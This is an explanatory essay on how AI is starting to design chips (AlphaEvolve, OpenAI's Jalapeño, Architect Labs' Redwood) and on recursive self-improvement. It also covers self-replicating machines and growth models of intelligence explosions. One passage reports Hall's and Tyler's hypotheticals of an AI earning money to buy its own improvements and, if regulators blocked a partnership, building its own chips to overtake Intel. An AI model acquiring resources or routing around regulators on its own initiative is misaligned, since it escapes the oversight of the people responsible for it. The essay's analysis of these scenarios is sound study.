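In 2025, AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that made a Gemini kernel 23% faster, also improved a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices. It rewrote the Verilog for part of the circuit to remove some unnecessary bits. TPU engineers checked that the circuit still gave the right answers, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip. But Google DeepMind noted in its technical paper that the synthesis software had independently found the same saving. The change showed that a language model could improve expert chip code, though it probably made little difference to the chip.

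Design software companies now sell AI agents for this kind of work. Synopsys has AgentEngineer, and Cadence, its main competitor, introduced the ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026. These agents write design code and tests, run existing design tools and try to fix the errors they find. Cadence advertises productivity gains of up to tenfold, but this is the company's own figure for particular tasks and does not mean chips reach the factory ten times sooner.

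The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom for *inference* (running trained models). OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team explore possible designs, shorten verification and improve the arithmetic circuits. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report company figures showing that AI helped make the chip's vector units 8% smaller and its matrix units 10% smaller. If the vector units had taken up 20% of the chip and the matrix units 30%, the savings would free about 4.6% of its area.

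OpenAI measured Jalapeño's performance directly on working silicon. On three publicly available models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as comparable Nvidia systems, based on the chips' rated power. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the same advanced memory as Jalapeño. They calculate that Jalapeño also beats Rubin on work per watt.

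Little of this advantage can be traced to AI. The architecture reduces data movement, and human engineers did much of the design. AI's effect on development speed is also hard to isolate. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years as the usual time for such a chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. OpenAI attributes the project's pace to its models, Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software teams, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

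AI's contribution to programming the finished chip is much clearer. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing kernels by human experts. The gain for the whole model would be smaller, because the rest of the software was unchanged.

### Redwood and other chips designed mainly by AI

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, has handed much more of the design work to AI. *Redwood* (2026) describes an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, that the company intends for robots and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. From this, an AI system produced the design code, tests, formal proofs, low-level software and kernels in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification.

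Redwood runs on a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, and does not yet exist as a manufactured chip of its own. A small version on an FPGA runs language models with several billion weights, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family. After a change to the specification, the system could verify a new version and load it onto the FPGA in less than 48 hours.

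Redwood's performance figures are projections. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the company measured Redwood on the FPGA at 250 megahertz and used the results to estimate its performance if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process. Compared with measured figures for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small AI computer, the company estimates that Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the output while using about 47% less power. The projection could be wrong if, for example, the manufactured circuits turn out slower or use more power than the model predicts.

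Power alone can also be a misleading measure. *A3D* (2026) describes a system that turned code for a calculation in molecular physics into an accelerator without human help. The accelerator would use an estimated 1.04 watts, compared with 3.6 for an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin. But it would take nearly four times as long, so it would use slightly more energy per calculation, 8.2 millijoules against 7.6.

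*CHIA* (2026) cites two reports from a team called Verkor, one on an agent that designed a general-purpose processor able to run Linux and another on an agent that designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. These results make it plausible that AI can do most of the work of designing modest chips. Designing a large data-centre chip like Jalapeño is much harder, and no company has yet reported giving AI the whole job.

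### What would close the loop

Chip design becomes a self-improvement loop only if a new chip runs the software that designs the next one. Architect Labs reports a small example, in which a Qwen model running on the Redwood chip found improvements for Redwood's next version. The company calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). But a different AI system had designed Redwood, and the Qwen model would presumably have found much the same improvements on an Nvidia chip. In RSI, the new hardware has to improve the design process, for instance by letting the model evaluate more options in the same time.

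Google has many of the parts of a full loop. AlphaChip laid out sections of TPUs, Google trains Gemini models on TPUs, and Gemini helped AlphaEvolve improve a TPU circuit. But people connected these steps, and AI improved only a small part of each new chip. OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Its models ran on Nvidia hardware while they helped design the Jalapeño chip, but test chips have since run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model. If later versions of these models run on Jalapeño and help design its successors, OpenAI will have a full loop.

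Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded, has made this its main goal. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a language model that cost the company $32 million to develop. Ricursive says a variant of the model powers its chip design platform, but the announcement gives good results for programming and none for chips, and the model was designed to run efficiently on Nvidia hardware. Having its own model may still be useful to Ricursive, because Anthropic limits how effective Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are on some requests about advanced AI development, including the design of AI chips, according to Anthropic documentation that Willison quotes.

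Even a complete loop would not be enough. Chips improved for decades while people did the design, so the gain from AI has to be measured against what people would have achieved without it. If engineers alone could double performance per watt in the next generation, and engineers with AI reach 2.2 times, AI's contribution is 10%. Similarly, Redwood has to compete with future Nvidia products as well as current ones. According to Buntz, Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Orin Nano in the first half of 2027 with twice its inference performance.

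For RSI, this 10% gain must also improve the next design. If design software with 10% more computing power produces a chip that is 1% better than it would otherwise have been, the feedback factor *k* from the compiler example is 0.1. The gain then grows from 10% to only about 11%, however many generations follow. AI might add another 10% in each generation, but that would be steady progress with little feedback.

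Faster chips could have a larger effect by making models more capable, since better models might find designs that the old ones would never have found. The chip route then joins the intelligence-first route, because better software does much of the redesigning. Jalapeño can contribute to this only indirectly, because OpenAI built it for inference. For example, it could run more copies of an AI agent or free other chips for training.

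### Why verification and fabrication set the pace

Jalapeño shows how long one cycle of the loop currently takes. The dates for manufacture and bring-up follow from the account by Shan and colleagues, and the last row depends on OpenAI's plan to start using the chips by the end of 2026.

| Stage | Approximate dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | February to November 2025 | 9 months |
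| Manufacture and packaging | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Bring-up and first measurements | May to August 2026 | 3 months |
| Preparation for first use | August to December 2026 | 4 months |

The total is 22 months. If AI reduced design and verification to two weeks, as Architect Labs reports for the much smaller Redwood, the total would still be about 13 and a half months, so the loop would run only about 1.6 times as fast. Large-scale use takes longer still. Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's 2027 production to come at the end of the year.

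Google's dates also support this. Google sent AlphaChip's layouts for Trillium to the factory in October 2022 and announced the chip in May 2024, 19 months later. Companies save time by starting a new generation before the previous one is ready, and OpenAI was already well into its second generation in August 2026. But the second generation can then gain little from design software running on the first, so a new chip may not benefit the design process until two generations later.

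Software can evaluate many chip designs at once, but manufacturing a chip is slow because the factory has to build each layer on top of the last. Processing many wafers in parallel produces more chips but doesn't finish the first one any sooner.

Verification takes so long because a chip has too many possible states to test them all. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion billion tests a second, trying every pair would take about ten trillion years. Engineers therefore test a sample of situations. They also list situations or parts of the design that the tests should exercise, and measure *coverage*, the share of that list the tests have exercised. Every block of Redwood reached 95% coverage. If the list for a block had 10,000 entries, the tests would have missed 500 of them, and the list might also leave out an important situation.

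When AI writes both the design and the tests, it can also misread the specification the same way in both, and the faulty design will then pass. Formal proofs can cover every possible input, but only for properties that someone has stated correctly. Earlier formally verified systems also took teams of experts years to build, though *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) suggests that this is changing. One person directing AI agents took a system with formal verification at each layer from an empty file to tape-out in five weeks, on a manufacturing run shared with other people's designs.

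Engineers check so carefully because a serious fault in a chip can mean another six months in the factory, whereas a bad version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code wasted only one round of tests. If each attempt had a 50% chance of such a fault, a project would need two attempts on average. Even successful chips often go through more than one version. By August 2026, a factory was already making a second version of Jalapeño, with about 25% better performance per watt.

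FPGAs avoid this wait, since engineers can load a new design in minutes and correct it the next day. A loop that ran entirely on FPGAs could complete a cycle in days. But the same design usually runs several times slower on an FPGA than on a chip made for it, and uses more power. An AI system could use FPGAs to try out many designs quickly, but to get most of the benefit from the best one, it would have to wait for a factory to make the chip.

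## What each route needs before it can begin

Just as the chip route relies on factories, each of the other routes to recursive self-improvement (RSI) relies on something that people currently supply:

| Route | What must already exist | Who supplies it today | Hardest missing piece | What would remove the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-first | A model that can do AI research, and computers to train and run it | AI companies and chipmakers | Judging which research is worth doing | Models that judge research as well as people do, and chips made without human labour |
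| Self-replication-first | Machines that can make all their own parts, and a description of those machines | Engineers and parts suppliers | Production closure, then a path from copying to design | A complete set of machines small enough to build |
| Chip | AI skilled at chip design, design tools and factories | AI companies, design software companies and chipmakers | Manufacturing without human staff | Robots that can build and run chip factories |

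### How the routes depend on one another

A program can improve its own software without new chips, but it needs existing chips to start. In 2007, Hall estimated that only the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers could run a human-level AI. These machines cost millions of dollars each and already had other users. AI companies have far more computing power now, but their chips still come from other companies' factories.

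A physical replicator needs either a designer or a very long time to evolve. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce human intelligence, and human engineers have not yet built a machine with production closure. If an AI system designed the replicator instead, the self-replication-first route would depend on the intelligence-first route.

The chip route needs skilled AI and factories. It also needs existing computers, but that alone doesn't make it a self-improvement loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to distinguish needing computers from gaining speed as they improve. He asked how much later Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had sealed computers from 2018, which they could use but not study. Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and couldn't answer.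 If the old computers caused a long delay but the future ones saved little time, chip design would need good computers without gaining much from better ones.

RSI can start well below superhuman ability if people do the work that machines can't yet do. Yampolskiy mentions a more general objection, that RSI is a "Catch 22" because it needs superhuman ability to get started. This would be true if a machine had to do everything itself from the beginning. But the Darwin Gödel Machine started with an agent that solved only 20% of its coding tasks, and people provided the fixed parts of the loop. Such a loop depends on people until machines can do that work too.

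### The information in a replicator and in a brain

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that replicators need much less information than intelligence does. They put the description of a replicator at between 100 and a trillion (10¹²) bits, whether it is a machine, a program or a living thing. Estimates for the human brain vary even more, depending on what they count. With NASA's lunar factory added for comparison, the figures are:

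| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| Simplest self-copying programs | 16 to 808 |
| Human genome, compressed | Less than about 10⁸ |
| Memories a person can consciously recall | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Description of NASA's lunar factory | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Human brain, at one bit per synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| All nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime | 10²⁰ |

Freitas and Merkle estimated a similar gap in computing power. They expected a microscopic robot that repairs cells to need at most a billion operations a second, and a human-equivalent AI to need at least 10,000 times as many. They concluded that people would probably build basic general-purpose replicators long before an AI.

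The estimates support the narrower conclusion that a replicator can work without an intelligent program on board, as computer viruses and bacteria also show. The self-replication-first route is therefore possible in principle.

A machine with a short description can still be hard to build. The lunar factory's description doesn't supply the equipment for making its parts, and the simplest self-copying programs are short only because the computer running them does nearly all the copying.

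The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the description of a replicator against the contents of an adult brain, which a person isn't born with. The human genome describes how to grow a body whose brain can then learn, and at less than 10⁸ bits it is over 2,000 times shorter than the description of the lunar factory. So an intelligent being can be simpler than a replicator when both are measured by their descriptions. The genome relies on a mother's body and a rich environment, but the factory's description also leaves a lot out.

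The same distinction applies to AI. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 trillion bits, more than Freitas and Merkle allow for any replicator. But a much shorter training program sets those bits using data, so nobody has to design them one by one.

Marvin Minsky told Freitas and Merkle that a person's knowledge might fit in a few hundred megabytes, about a hundredth of the space needed to describe the factory.

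They also pointed out that replicators came long before intelligence on Earth, but evolution had to start with replicators because natural selection works only on things that reproduce. An engineer can build a program that reasons without first building one that copies itself. So far, events have gone against their forecast. AI now does a large share of AI research, while no physical machine can make all its own parts.

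### Why an AI might buy its improvements

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall argued that an AI trying to improve should get a job. He considered a single AI with the abilities of one person. He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked on AI and related fields, and assumed that together they made progress as fast as Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. His figures imply progress of about 60% a year, or 0.002% per researcher.

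An AI that worked alone on its own design would therefore be 0.02% better after ten years. If it worked as an accountant and spent its salary on the latest hardware each year, everyone else's progress would multiply its performance by about 110 over the same period. Even if Hall's estimate of the number of researchers is 100 times too high, the AI would improve by only 0.2% a year on its own, far less than the 60% a year it would gain by buying new hardware.

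By the same reasoning, Hall thought an AI that is good at designing chips should sell its designs and buy better software with the money. He allowed one exception, for an AI that had grown large enough to match the whole market's rate of progress on its own. But he expected the size required to keep increasing, because companies such as Intel would also be using AI to improve their chip-building.

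By Yampolskiy's definition, an AI that followed this advice would not be recursively self-improving, since it would buy better hardware instead of engineering it. Hall was willing to call it RSI because each purchase would help the AI earn more and so buy more. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* applies this to the fear that one AI could outgrow all its rivals, which assumes that self-improvement is the fastest way to improve. If trade is faster, an AI that cuts itself off from the economy falls behind.

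Hall's argument is strongest for one AI among many human researchers. Tyler replies in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* that an AI researcher can be copied, so its arrival could have a much greater effect than adding one person. A highly capable AI might also earn so much that even a small share of its income would fund an enormous amount of research. Tyler expects it to buy its hardware at first, then offer Intel a partnership if it had better ideas about chips. If regulators blocked the partnership, it might develop its own chips and overtake Intel.

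Hall described a case in which AI does most of the research. He imagined 30,000 copies of an AI replacing the 30,000 researchers, with the researchers' salaries paying for the computers. As computers became cheaper and the copies improved their own software, the group would grow to the equivalent of about five billion people in a decade. Hall called this fanciful and treated the growth rate as an upper limit.

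Recursive self-improvement seems less fanciful now. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If AI systems do most of the research behind the products on the market, an AI that buys its improvements is buying the work of other AIs. Hall could still be right that no single system should work alone, but the industry as a whole would be improving itself recursively.

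The case for buying remains much stronger in manufacturing, because copying a model gives a company more researchers but no more factories. OpenAI followed a mixed strategy with its Jalapeño chip, designing it with Broadcom and leaving the manufacturing to others.

### Why software would come first

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, chip technology second and chip production last. It puts software first mainly because the work happens entirely on computers. AI companies can also record how their own staff do this work to generate the training data they need, and they have a strong incentive to automate it because a software improvement brings gains sooner than a new chip or factory. As the quick gains run out, Forethought expects companies to move on to slower ones.

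Research on chip technology is also mostly mental work, but the people who do it work for other companies, so AI companies have less data to train on. The tasks are more varied than in software, and many of the experiments have to be done physically, which makes it harder to give an AI automatic feedback. A single AI company could automate its own software research, but to automate chip technology research it would need the cooperation of companies in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

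Chip production comes last because it involves many kinds of physical work, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI.

The evidence so far fits this order. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, has designed a few modest chips and does very little of the physical work in chip factories. But the stages overlap, so AI could take over parts of chip design before it takes over the last parts of AI research. An AI system did nearly all the design work on Redwood, while Anthropic's researchers still choose most of their own problems.

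Forethought acknowledges that its stages could be divided further. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without changing its equipment, but when ASML's researchers improve a machine that prints circuits, someone has to build and install the new machine before it can make chips. Chip design could therefore join a fast loop well before research on manufacturing equipment does.

### What chipmakers know but have not written down

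Much of what chipmakers know is *tacit knowledge*, skill that they have not written down and may find hard to explain. Forethought gives this as a reason for delay, noting that specialists in chip technology pass on their knowledge "from master to apprentice". It can also be a more serious objection to the chip route, because an AI that had read every published paper on chips might still be unable to run a factory.

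Small differences in skill matter a lot in chipmaking because the process has so many steps. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of going right, only 37% of the chips will work. If experienced engineers raise that chance to 99.99%, 90% will work. An engineer might do this by noticing that one machine drifts slightly after cleaning, and might never write that down.

This knowledge is also spread across thousands of people at many companies. The engineers who keep a printing machine running may know little about the chemicals another team uses on the same wafer, so an AI company couldn't get all of it by hiring a few experts.

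Chipmakers have started to record more of what happens in their factories. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) reports that Samsung has built a platform for sharing manufacturing data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time. Samsung wants to develop it into an AI system that operates factories, and eventually to run factories without people. The headline presents unstaffed factories as a way to make the company less vulnerable to strikes.

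Such data may not include an engineer's reasons for changing a setting, but an AI might not need the reasons if it can learn from the measurements which changes improve the chips. It could also learn as an apprentice does, by working beside experienced staff and asking questions. Once an AI had learned the job, a company could copy it instead of having experts train each new apprentice. Tacit knowledge is therefore more likely to slow the automation of chipmaking than to prevent it, provided the companies and their employees cooperate.

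### Robots that build chip factories and more robots

The chip route and the self-replication-first route combine in a system where robots build and run chip factories that make chips for more robots. A chip factory would supply the one part that the invented robot described earlier couldn't make. But the factory needs so many other machines and materials that the complete system has to include a large part of modern industry.

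Binder treats the whole economy as such a system, in which workers are the one thing that industry can't manufacture. If robots could do the work, industry could make them too, and no part of the economy would depend on the size of the human population. Using government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, Binder found that the robots and chips needed to replace human workers would be a small fraction of total output. Even if they cost ten times as much, the economy could grow almost as fast.

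This plan needs intelligence before replication. Binder assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and argues that it could also control a robot, because remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began using them to perform surgery. Binder concludes that robots mainly lack good control, since their bodies are already good enough for much skilled work.

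In an economic model by Trammell and Korinek, fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, is enough to raise economic growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not be. By this measure, self-replication would have the more dependable effect once it started, though it is much further from starting.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places rather than factories.

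Some robots help to make robots. In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou that can produce 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes. The company's humanoids stack, load and carry materials there alongside human staff, although Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes the factory as "robots making robots". Robotic arms, which are much less flexible than humanoids, also help with production. Other companies still have to supply parts such as motors and chips.

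The scarcest parts are *reducers*, precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière count six reducers of one common type in a typical humanoid. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots if none went to other uses. Reducers are far easier to make than chips, since they don't need a clean room and their tolerances are measured in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

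Robots have only started to enter the less automated parts of chipmaking. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reports that Samsung has set up a group to develop robots for its chip factories, probably starting with routine maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that the humanoid robot Atlas will soon begin tests at a chip factory. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, writes that the three rival memory makers are reportedly working on a common standard for charging factory robots. These are early steps towards factories without staff, and none of them involves robots building a chip factory.

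This system might be able to grow before robots can do every job. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had disappeared could do the remaining task. But they would first have to learn it. Millions of people could learn to pack boxes within days, but a former lorry driver might need years of training to find faults in a chip factory. If the remaining task were that hard to learn, the small number of people who could teach it would limit how fast the whole system could grow.

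## How fast each loop could run

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each cycle takes. Most published models deal mainly with the first factor, using equations economists developed for ordinary technological progress.

### Equations for growth that feeds on itself

Let A measure how capable an AI system is, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A increases. A simple model of self-improvement is

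dA/dt = k × A^r,

where k sets the overall pace and r sets how strongly the rate depends on present capability. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

- If r = 0, A rises by the same amount every year.
- If r is between 0 and 1, A rises faster and faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0.5, it takes 41% longer.
- If r = 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
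- If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. With r = 2, it takes half as long.

Suppose r = 2 and the first doubling takes a year. The second takes six months and the third takes three months, so any number of doublings takes less than two years in total. In the equation, A therefore reaches infinity on a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*, and on a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote.

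Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works on these models expects this to happen in reality. An equation can fit for a while and then fail. For example, the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years (r = 2), but the rate has fallen since the 1960s.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

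In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a more detailed equation for research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for people finding the easy ideas first.

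If L stays fixed, the exponent of A is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. This fits the record of industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research effort to keep up steady progress (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

In AI research, better software can increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, C is the computing power available to run it, and A is the efficiency of the software. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, because a program that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies. Jones's equation becomes

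dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With a fixed number of chips, progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles once. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, but Eth and Davidson use r for λ/β in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Either both numbers are above 1 or neither is, but they are rarely equal.

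If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the returns to research are 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 93% as long as the last, so an infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first.

This acceleration is gentle. The first ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take 7.5 times as long as the first doubling alone. That multiple would be 10 if the exponent were exactly 1, and about 14 if λ and β swapped values, which would make the exponent 0.9. A small change in the returns to research therefore determines whether progress eventually explodes or fades, but makes less than a twofold difference to how long the first thousandfold improvement takes.

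Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, he treats the result as something of a lower bound.

### Why generation time matters

These equations assume that every tiny improvement starts to help at once. In practice, a company has to finish training a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time falls towards zero.

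If each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the last, a starting capability of 10 grows to 10¹⁶ after one year and 10²⁵⁶ after two. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it never produces a singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

The generation time must also fall quickly enough. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who work on making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, so there is a singularity. But if successive generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time slowly grows without limit and there is no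 singularity.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. Improving by the same small amount in every generation is enough to meet the second condition. Even enormous improvements can't produce a singularity if the generation times shrink too slowly.

A continuous equation, such as dA/dt = A log A, can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Only a narrow range of continuous equations behave like this, but it is normal in models with a generation time. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would not be evidence of an approaching singularity.

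Since no training run or factory can finish in zero time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Progress first speeds up while AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes a fast exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. The exponential phase assumes that each generation brings the same percentage improvement. If the percentages kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential.

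Progress could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, ten years of progress would take one year.

### The length of one trip on each route

The first four rows below follow estimates by Forethought, and the last is the trial value from NASA's 1980 study.

| Loop | Slowest step | Time for one trip |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an existing AI model | Further training and testing | Days to months |
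| Training a new AI model | The training run | About three months |
| Designing better chips | Manufacturing them | Many months |
| Building more chip factories | Construction | Years |
| Copying the lunar factory | Making 100 tons of components | One year |

The intelligence-first loop takes the least time per cycle, and AI might shorten it further by making training more efficient. If a company's software becomes ten times as efficient, it can repeat a 90-day training run in nine days or use the full 90 days to train a more capable model, but it can't do both with the same gain.

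Adjusting an existing model avoids the long training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that selected adjustments were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. An agent could redesign the software around its model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such a quick loop to run out if the model stays the same.

On the chip route, OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 22 months from the start of design to its planned first use. If every generation took that long and doubled the computing power of the last, computing power would grow by about 46% a year.

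A self-copying machine with a fixed generation time grows exponentially. If all the lunar factories worked together on each new one, their number would grow faster than a yearly doubling, because the first copy would take a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year. These build times shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. After ten years, the roughly 12,000 factories would have to finish a new one every 44 minutes, so practical limits on construction would probably slow them down long before then.

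A population of replicators can grow faster than this only if later machines copy themselves more quickly. Forethought points to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as evidence that replicators can build computing hardware very fast. It acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. Flies also build themselves from food that other organisms have made.

### Estimates of the returns to research

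Researchers usually estimate the returns by comparing how fast software efficiency and research input have grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by two groups whose work Epoch AI uses (Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill).

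| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

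Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether software progress would accelerate on a fixed number of chips. Estimates differ most on how fast efficiency is improving. The falling price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science implies that software improves efficiency about 3.2-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, attribute only about 9% a year to changes that help equally at every scale.

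The estimates also come from years when companies were adding both chips and people. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more experiments, in which case the returns to research would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

Tadepalli also disputes the assumption in Jones's equation that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An explosion therefore requires AI to do more kinds of research task and to become cheaper to run. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. Companies have to spread the same computing power over more tasks if AI learns new ones without becoming cheaper.

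Tadepalli estimates progress on new tasks using METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and that the returns to progress on new tasks are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

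The result for new tasks may be too optimistic, because it assumes that AI learns short tasks before long ones. Choosing between two research proposals might take an expert half an hour, yet in the TASTE experiments most models did little better than guessing.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a better model would have to help researchers for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Assuming returns of 1, they find that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

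Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over a similar period, Anthropic's staff began reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. If the staff overestimated and the true gain was twofold, the gain per point is about 4%.

But the threshold depends on the returns. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8%, and the fourfold gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each extra point to become more valuable, because recent models help with research far more than early ones did.

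METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't settle the question either, because automating research can speed up progress at first even if the returns are below 1 and progress later slows.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord adds that METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI completed every task of the tested kind without error, even if it was still poor at other things.

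The returns look higher for hardware. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research input has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. It expects less from AI research alone, because the past input also included physical experiments and equipment. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so the returns should be about 1, and higher if the robots also improve their own design.

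Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology, 80% for chip production, and 90% for all three together. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. On these estimates, the loops that take longest to complete a cycle are the most likely to accelerate.

### The distance to physical limits

Even if progress accelerates, it has to stop somewhere. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits, although its summary gives a figure ten times higher. The estimate has two parts:

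- Training the first AI that matches the best human experts might take about 10²⁹ calculations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement.
- Software might then become another ten million times as efficient as the brain.

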